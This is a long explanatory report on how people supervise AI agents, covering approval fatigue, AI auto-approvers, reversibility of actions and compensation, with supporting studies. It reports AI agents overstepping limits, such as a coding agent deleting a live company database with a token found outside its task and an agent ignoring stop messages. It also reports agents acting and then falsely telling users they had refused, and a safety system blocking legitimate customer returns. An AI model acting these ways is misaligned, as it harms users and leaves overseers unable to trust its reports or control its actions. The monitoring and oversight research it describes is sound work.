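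Other schemes rate an agent as a whole. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The calendar assistant does not fit a single level, since its user is an observer while it reads and an approver when it sends. Feng and colleagues also point out that a developer chooses how much autonomy to allow, whatever the agent's capability, so a company can give a very capable model almost no authority or a weak one far too much.

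### Approval, monitoring and audit

Suppose an agent tidying a shared drive starts deleting the wrong folders, one every two seconds. If it has to ask before each deletion, a supervisor who reads the first request carefully loses nothing. If she only monitors the agent and takes 30 seconds to notice and stop it, she loses about 15 folders. If she only audits its log at the end of the day, the agent has already finished, and she can only try to restore what it deleted.

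Approving every action gives the most protection in theory, but it takes the most attention. Monitoring takes less attention but depends on a working stop control. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting emails after she sent messages telling it to stop.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before an agent started, worked out a plan with it, monitored it and reviewed its work afterwards. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

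### How much do people let agents do?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made using Claude models. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve some actions. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

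Claude made all these classifications because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data. The researchers checked its work on data they could read. When Claude reported that a call had no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Some customers may also have people check the results later, which Claude could not detect.

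Irreversible calls are 0.8% of all calls, but their share of the risk can be much larger. Suppose irreversible and reversible calls go wrong equally often, but a wrong irreversible call costs $1,000 and a wrong reversible one costs $1. The irreversible calls would then cause 89% of the expected loss. Longer tasks are also more likely to include an irreversible call. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

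Claude also judged each call by itself, which can miss a danger created by two calls together. For example, deleting a backup looks harmless while the original file exists, and deleting the original then looks recoverable to anyone who doesn't know the backup is gone. The sample over-represents work with many small steps, such as repeatedly editing files. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, so the 0.8% figure is weak evidence about an agent that mainly writes to customers.

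People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude detected human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Other agents work under closer supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. Accuracy alone can be a poor guide to how much supervision an agent will need. In a test cited in the same paper, two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone, but to reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

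For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute collected 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026. An AI model sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months.

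Downloads are a rough measure of use. Only a fifth of the packages had download figures, and Stein counted each installation of a package as one use of every tool in it. Some developers will have installed a package, tried it once and never used it again. The 65% is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%, because most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, and edits are usually reversible. But mistaken payments are harder to reverse, and Stein found that the number of packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

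General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. These tools make it harder to limit an agent to particular functions. A company can block a tool that only sends cryptocurrency, but an agent can use the same browser tool to look up a price and to place an order. Permission to use the browser therefore allows both, unless something checks each action the agent takes there.

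### Supervision by experienced users

Anthropic also studied people using Claude Code, its coding agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

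Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but part of the increase could come from automatic approval itself, because users who don't approve each action can't stop a bad one by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions by February were unusually heavy users and may have worked differently from the start.

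In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone or had changed the requirements. Many interruptions were therefore ordinary collaboration, so a rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that people were catching more errors.

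The agent can also stop to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognizes that it is unsure, but an agent that has confidently misread an instruction is unlikely to ask.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests tend to stop reading them carefully, a tendency called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

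People who accept nearly all of an AI agent's requests may still be reading them, because most requests are harmless. Planting errors among the requests is a better test of attention than the acceptance rate, as it is for bank clerks who rarely overrule a credit score.

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid professional testers as they worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one ordinary request was replaced on screen by a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

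Fatigue made the testers worse, but they missed about 83% of the commands even near the start, so it can't be the main explanation. They may have learned from other software to click through such messages, or may not have understood the commands. They also had little to lose, because the files weren't theirs, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the automatic alternative.

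Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected 39% of the plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will have been matters of taste, but they suggest that people read the plans. Users also have only one plan to review, whereas the same task might generate dozens of permission requests. But approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it.

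Too many permission requests can also lead users to give an agent more authority than they would otherwise have chosen. In August, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had let its coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python". A Python program can delete files, send data or do almost anything else on the computer, so this permission is broader than it sounds.

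*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the effect of this on safety. Its calculations show that sending more actions to a reviewer who tires can make the outcome less safe, so the best number to send is lower than all of them. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous. A person who reviews all 500 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones stops, on average, half of one. If a filter picks out 20 actions, including 9 of the dangerous ones, and the person catches half of those, she stops four or five. (These numbers are invented, and the paper's results also come from a model rather than from tests on people.)

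### How well do automatic approvers work?

Developers now use a second AI model to filter an agent's requests. In Codex, most actions take place inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where the agent can edit certain files and run commands but can't reach the rest of the computer or the internet. When an action would go outside the sandbox, the agent's request goes to a separate AI reviewer. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

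Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The user therefore received three requests instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required. Most of the reduction in review came from the sandbox, which limits the damage an unreviewed action can do.

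Claude Code's version is called auto mode. It aims to stop mistakes such as one from Anthropic's incident log, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar reviewer for Cursor. The developers' own pages give these results:

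| Automatic approver | Dangerous actions stopped | Effect on other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, early 2026 | 83% of 52 real cases where the agent overstepped its instructions | Blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 89% of the commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Not measured in this test |
| Codex, April 2026 | 90.3% of artificial cases where the agent overstepped | Approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox |
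| Cursor, 2026 | No published figure | Blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews |

The rows come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the products. The first test is the most realistic because the agent actually attempted those actions, but it covered only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history, which the request didn't cover. A human reviewer who had written the request would know what she meant by it.

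An approver can also miss harm that doesn't appear in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly what the user had asked for, but a tool for deploying a project also overwrote its source code, and a database update also deleted three tables. The paper's alternative is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the approver a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user needed. These reports raised the average cost of approval from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task.

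In the experiment with paid testers, having a person approve every action as well as using auto mode would have added very little protection. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it let through. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, so they were worse at catching the commands auto mode missed than the ones it blocked.

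Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The February figures on automatic approval therefore describe a period when people had to choose it, and the share is probably much higher now. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense if they review a few such changes with full attention, but the testers' results suggest that it would fail if those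 changes arrived among hundreds of routine requests.

### Is being able to intervene enough?

Anthropic concluded from its February study that good supervision requires being able to intervene when it matters, but not approving every action. It advised policymakers against requiring such approval, saying this would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. The later results on testers support that advice.

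Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that a stream of approval requests works badly, but they doubt that people will stay able to intervene. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because someone who relies on agents for a long time gets less practice at the work, thinks less critically about it and loses track of what the system is doing. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines do more, but still have to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

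Anthropic's position assumes that people will notice when they need to step in. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who did programming tasks with a coding agent and could intervene at any time. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, in many cases because they ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem.

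More information about an agent's steps may not be enough for people to catch its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who read a step-by-step record of an agent's actions on a computer still missed small errors with large effects. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

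The evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' claim about lost skills is weaker. Much of the research cited in their position paper concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or relies on self-reports. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom worried about losing their understanding of their own code. These worries are reasonable, but neither study measured whether people had become worse at finding errors.

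The fall in the testers' catch rate from 17% to 5% also doesn't show whether they lost skill or got tired, because it happened within a single session. A tired reviewer may recover after a break, without the practice needed to regain a lost skill. The before-and-after study of doctors performing colonoscopies comes closer to measuring lost skill, but it concerned a different kind of AI.

By contrast, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99, and concluded that they keep control of their agents instead of accepting whatever the agents produce. But these developers learned to program before agents existed, so the result is less reassuring about people who start their careers supervising agents and may never acquire the same skills.

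Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas someone using an agent has to authorise actions while keeping track of a long plan. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise a concern about training. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success, approvals from tired users could teach a model to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely. They present this as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

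Their proposed remedies include having people regularly do some of the work without AI, and planting known errors to see whether supervisors catch them. A company could also combine these to test the disagreement. It could follow two groups of developers for a year, one that always uses agents and one that works unaided one day a week, and plant the same faults in both groups' work. If the catch rate fell only in the first group, that would be good evidence of lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance. If employers used the results to judge staff, people might learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

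## Which AI actions can be undone?

If an AI agent's mistake gets past its supervisor, the damage depends on whether anyone can undo it. If the agent files a document in the wrong folder, someone can move it in a minute, but if it emails the document to a competitor, nobody can undo the disclosure, because deleting the email won't erase what the competitor has learned.

The existence of an undo command does not settle the matter. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring exactly what was there before:

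- Someone or something saved the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The actor can write that state back without another person's intervention.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose an agent changes a customer's delivery address by mistake. If the database keeps only the latest address, the old one is gone. If a log still shows the old address but only an administrator can edit the record, the customer has to wait for the administrator. If a courier has already delivered a parcel to the wrong house, correcting the record won't bring the parcel back.

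### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom to give an agent in each. Several examples in the table come from their tests. Git is a program that keeps the history of a project's files.

| Class | What undoing takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
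| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Recording a change in a project's Git history | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, leads to an acceptable result | Creating a database table, which a second command can delete | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work | Closing a browser tab that contains unsaved text | Ask every time |
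| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a confidential file to an outsider | Never act without explicit approval |

The table example is in R2 because deleting a new table does not always remove every trace of it. In one test, the database had set up automatic numbering for the new table, and deleting that table left an empty internal table that few users would notice.

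The classes don't measure severity. If an agent wrongly shuts down a clinic's booking system for a morning, staff may be able to restore it completely, but the patients who couldn't book have still lost that time.

An action's class also depends on how a company has set up its systems. Overwriting a value in a database is R4 by default, because the old value disappears. When the researchers saved the old value first, they could restore it unless someone had changed the same row in the meantime. A company can therefore move some private changes from R4 to R1 by requiring a confirmed copy before the agent acts, but it can't do this for disclosures.

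Even closing a browser tab can't always be fully undone. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor, the kind with formatting buttons, was lost in all three.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use, from 20 providers and projects. They rated 62.1% of them R0, 5.8% R1, 3.4% R2, 7.3% R3 and 21.5% R4. Of the 203 tools that can change something, they rated 57% R4.

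This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible because Anthropic counted actions and this study counted tools. An agent may read a thousand files for every message it sends. The draft also rates each tool by the broadest effect it can have, so a tool that accepts any database command would count as R4 even if agents mostly use it to look things up.

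### How far is reversibility a matter of judgement?

Sufi later reviewed 150 of the tools with an AI's help and rated 148 of them. Sufi's ratings matched the draft for 75 tools (51%), were stricter for 67 and were more lenient for 6.

The 51% figure does not measure how often two independent people would agree. Sufi is one of the paper's two authors, and for 139 of the 148 tools he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. AI had also helped write the draft. The figure also doesn't show which set of ratings is right.

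Sufi and the draft disagreed mostly about the middle classes. His ratings matched the draft for 58 of the 68 tools in R0 and R4 (85%), but for only 17 of the 80 rated tools in R1, R2 and R3 (21%). Of the 31 tools that the draft put in R1, he left only one there.

Some of the differences were mistakes. For example, the AI proposed R0 for a browser search tool and missed that the tool can also write its results to a file. Others came from questions that the definitions leave open, such as whether an automatic notification means that an outsider has seen the change. Suppose an agent moves a meeting to Friday and moves it back a minute later. The calendar is as it was, but a client has received two confusing emails. The draft doesn't count incidental notifications, so it could put the action in R1, while a reviewer who counts them would choose a stricter class.

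Actions that change nothing and actions that are permanent therefore seem fairly easy to recognise, but the rest are much harder to sort. This is awkward for a company, because the suggested policy treats each of the classes in between differently. An agent may make an R1 change without asking, and an R2 change if it fits an approved budget, but it has to ask before every R3 change.

Testing an undo procedure is more reliable than debating how to rate it. By testing, Waghmare and Sufi found an exception to one of their own R1 ratings. The usual command for undoing a Git commit (a recorded change) restored everything they measured in ordinary cases. But when the commit completed a merge of two versions of a project, the command restored the files but not the markers showing that the merge was unfinished.

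### When undoing an action destroys later work

Suppose an agent rewrites the first paragraph of a shared report at 10:00, and a colleague adds a new paragraph at 11:00. At noon, someone notices that the agent's rewrite is wrong and restores the copy from 9:59. This removes the agent's error but also deletes the colleague's paragraph.

Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit, using four small text files in each situation. The results were the same for all four files.

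| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole old copy | Restore only if nothing has changed | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Removes the error | Removes the error | Removes the error |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to sort out | Removes the error and keeps the colleague's work |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to sort out | Leaves the file for a person to sort out |

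Restoring the whole saved copy is fine for a file that only the agent can edit. Restoring a file only if it hasn't changed since the agent's edit never destroyed anyone's work in these tests, but it would rarely undo anything in a document that people edit all day. Merging did best. It compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to work out which changes are the agent's.

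These tests used simple text, and nobody edited a file while the undo was running. A merge without conflicts can also leave a document wrong. Suppose the agent changes a unit price from $40 to $400, and a colleague then writes in the next paragraph that ten units will cost $4,000. Undoing the agent's change through a merge restores the $40 price but keeps the $4,000 total. The software finds no conflict because the edits are in different paragraphs, so someone has to read the result.

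Undoing can also remove the wrong change. In one of the Git tests, a colleague committed a change after the agent had committed its own. The standard command for going back one step then removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. Checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

Undoing an AI agent's action can erase data that someone added afterwards, and a check that compares the result with the starting point can miss the loss. In one test, someone added a row to a table that the agent had created. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also erased the row.

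### Compensation for tasks with several steps

Database designers faced this problem decades ago. A database can group several changes into a transaction, which either completes or changes nothing. But a long transaction may block other people from data they need. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long task into a series of short transactions, called a *saga*, and preparing a compensating transaction to amend the work if the series stops partway.

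Compensation, unlike restoring an old copy, aims to cancel the effects of one transaction while leaving intact the work that others have since built on it (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990, *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*). The database ends up consistent, but not necessarily as it would have been without the mistake. In the paper's example, a customer returns something to a shop. The sale may already have led the shop to order a replacement from its supplier and add the customer to a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether it cancels that order, whether it removes the customer from the list, and whether it gives a refund or store credit.

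The same method suits AI agents that do tasks in several steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but then can't book a car. The RAC software records every tool call and pairs each action with one that reverses it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". If the car booking fails, the software tries again, then looks for an alternative. If that fails too, it cancels the hotel and the flight, using the confirmation numbers in its log.

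The cancellations follow fixed rules instead of relying on the language model to remember what it has done. On complex problems, Perera and colleagues found this at least 1.5 to 8 times faster and cheaper than having a language model plan the recovery. But if the software can't find a reversing action for a tool, it assumes that the tool had no side effects. The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplification. It could be a dangerous one, because a tool may lack a reversing action precisely because nothing can reverse it. (Waghmare and Sufi's system makes the opposite assumption and treats unrecognised actions as R4.)

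An action that reverses another can also fail, so Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends making such actions safe to repeat. Sending "cancel booking 4512" twice does no harm, while sending "refund $400" twice could cost an extra $400.

Undoing an action can leave costs behind. Suppose cancelling a flight costs $150, cancelling the hotel costs $50 and cancelling the car is free. If the car booking fails and the agent cancels everything else, the traveller has $200 in fees and no trip. She might well prefer to keep the flight and hotel and take taxis. Microsoft notes in its *compensating transaction* guidance that one failed step doesn't always require cancelling all the others.

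The order of the steps also matters. If each booking has an independent 5% chance of failing, an agent that books the flight, then the hotel, then the car will run up about $16 in cancellation fees per trip on average. Booking the car first, then the hotel, then the flight reduces this to about $2, because the agent never has to cancel the flight. The drawback is that the last seat may sell while the agent is arranging the car. (The fees and failure rates are invented.)

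Other effects that remain after an action is reversed are harder to measure in money. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site for software designers, gives two examples. When a bank reverses a mistaken transfer, two entries remain in the record. When a company sends a letter in error, it can phone the customer and ask her to ignore it. The bank entries are harmless because the balance is correct, but the phone call is a weaker remedy if the letter told the customer that she was losing her home.

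*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation for any action that no later step can compensate for, such as sending an email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it is possible but prohibitively expensive.

Resetting an agent does not undo what it has already done. If an agent pays an invoice and its operator then restores its memory to a point before the payment, the payment still stands, but the agent has no record of it and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, describes this kind of duplication. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers include any way to roll back changes.

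### How a reversible action becomes permanent

Most ways of undoing an action have a time limit. A recycle bin may keep deleted files for 30 days, a hotel may allow free cancellation until two days before the stay, and a company may overwrite its backups every week. Once this *recovery window* closes, the action becomes permanent.

An AI action with a limited recovery period can be undone only if someone notices the error before that period ends. Suppose an agent deletes a folder that the finance team opens once every 90 days, and the recycle bin keeps deleted files for 30 days. If the deletion is equally likely to fall on any day between two uses, the team has a one in three chance of noticing in time. Keeping deleted files for 90 days would cover every case. Thirty days would also be enough if the agent notified the team on the day of the deletion and someone read the message.

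Late discovery can make an action harder to undo even when there is no deadline for undoing it. If someone spots a wrong price within an hour, there is only one number to correct. After a month, the price may be in hundreds of invoices, some of which customers will have paid. Correcting those invoices and payments would be harder than restoring the old price.

A delay before an action can serve a similar purpose. If an email program holds each message for 30 seconds, the sender can cancel it during that time because nobody has received it yet. Like any delay before an irreversible step, this helps only if someone learns of a reason to cancel before the delay ends.

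### Blocking actions that have no way back

An agent's software could also look for a way to undo each action before taking it, and refuse to act if there isn't one. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this, *POLAR*. People first write down which tools can reverse the effects of which others. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR uses these rules to look for a sequence of steps that would undo the change, and gives each step a score between 0 and 1.

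A step that can be reversed exactly scores close to 1, as does one that can be reversed only within certain limits, if those limits are met. A step scores less if compensating for it leaves a loss, such as a cancellation fee, and 0 if it uses something up for good or causes an effect outside the system. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

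Kang and colleagues tested six fairly small or old models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the airline tasks, four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two strongest lost points. In retail, five of the six models scored lower. The score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

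The actions POLAR blocked explain the retail results. It stopped GPT-OSS-120B 150 times from processing returns of delivered goods. A return may be hard to reverse, but it is often what the customer asked for, so knowing that an action is permanent isn't enough to tell whether it is a mistake.

The airline gains may not come from the search for a way to undo actions, either. In a separate test with one model, a stripped-down version that refused nearly every change raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. An agent that makes many wrong changes can score higher by making fewer changes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown POLAR to be better than blanket refusal. Nobody labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so how many harmful actions it prevented is unknown. Asking the customer to confirm irreversible actions would probably suit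 retail better. POLAR has a mode that does this, but there are no reliable results for it.

### Do agents take more care before irreversible actions?

If AI agents checked more thoroughly before taking permanent actions, as careful people do, designers would need fewer outside controls. Two studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether agents do this.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In one version of each task, the agent should go ahead. The other version has one change that should make the agent refuse or ask a question, such as a missing detail, a conflict between two records or a broken tool. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%.

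The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but held back correctly in only 59.1% of those where they should not.

About half of the tasks involved changing something, such as deleting a file, and the rest only asked for information. Models correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of the information tasks, so they were not noticeably more careful when a task involved changing something. But the two groups contained different tasks, and many changes are reversible, so this is only an indirect test of how agents treat irreversible actions.

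When a user asked for a flight to be cancelled and rebooked under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled it before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6% of all runs where the agent should have held back, it carried out the task or gave the answer anyway, then told the user it had refused. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, this happened in roughly one in ten of the runs that involved changing something. A user who believes such a message has no reason to try to undo the action, and it may be too late to do so by the time she finds out.

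*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models too, and every action in its main experiment was irreversible. In one of 16 types of task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The cancellation tool's description warns that the action is permanent. There may be two reservations under that name, and the researchers varied how much the agent's search revealed about this. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking. Each figure is based on 80 runs per model, with a few exceptions. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

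| What the search returned | 36 earlier models, average | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both matching reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation and a note that there may be more | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two reservations, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |

When the search gave a count of two reservations, the newest models always looked up the other one and never cancelled either without asking. They also went ahead with the cancellation nearly every time there was only one reservation, so they were not just refusing more often. These tasks are simpler than many in Liu's study, but today's best agents would probably beat the 59.5% there as well.

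Telling models to be careful is a cruder remedy. When Zhao and colleagues told the earlier models to act only within what the user's words authorised, the rate at which they acted when two reservations matched fell from 54% to 9%. But 16 of the 36 models then rarely acted even when only one reservation matched, and only 7 became clearly more selective.

The researchers also made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier models, by saying so in the tool's description and adding a tool to restore the record. Some models then went ahead more often, so they do treat permanent actions differently. In one condition, the rates of four models rose by 21 to 44 percentage points, and in another, the rates of three models rose by 29 to 38 points.

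It makes sense for an AI to act more freely when the user can reverse the action, but the user has to know there is something to reverse. Of the 12 models that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 mentioned the other record in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The test did not include the newest models.

Being careful doesn't help an agent when its search completely hides a second matching reservation. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's searches return the same results whether one record matches or two, it will act without asking equally often in both cases. It could be safe only by asking every time, even when just one record matches.

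Researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop whose lookup tool returned only the first match. When the wrong customer came first, 13 earlier models changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

Agents made fewer wrong changes when shown both accounts, but they often revealed one customer's details to the other while working out whose account it was. The lookup tool worked better when it asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched. Agents then changed no wrong accounts and completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name. The simulated customers always knew their street and gave it truthfully, but a shop would still need to confirm a caller's identity.

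## What happens when an AI agent changes live systems?

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

### The PocketOS deletion

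The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's *staging environment*, a separate version of the system for testing. When a login credential did not match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

To do this, it needed an access token, which works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete data.

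The agent then sent Railway one command to delete the volume that held the live database. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it said it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be true, but an AI's later explanation is weak evidence of how it reached a decision. The agent also quoted an instruction not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, but the purpose of the rule was clear enough.

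Early reports, such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, said that PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup. Later ones said that it had recovered its data. Both are right, because Crane restored the old backup first and the newer data was recovered later. The old backup let customers use the software again, but without the last three months of data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

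On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all of it back. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster, even for customers who have not set up their own backups.

Crane wrote his post 30 hours after the deletion, and many reports give that figure as the length of the outage. When he wrote it, his customers were already working from the old backup. It took until Sunday, about two days after the deletion, to get the rest of the data back.

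The repair took little of that time. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that, according to both men, Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once Cooper was dealing with Crane directly. If Railway had restored it on Friday, the rental firms would probably have had their bookings on Saturday morning.

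### Replit and the rollback that worked

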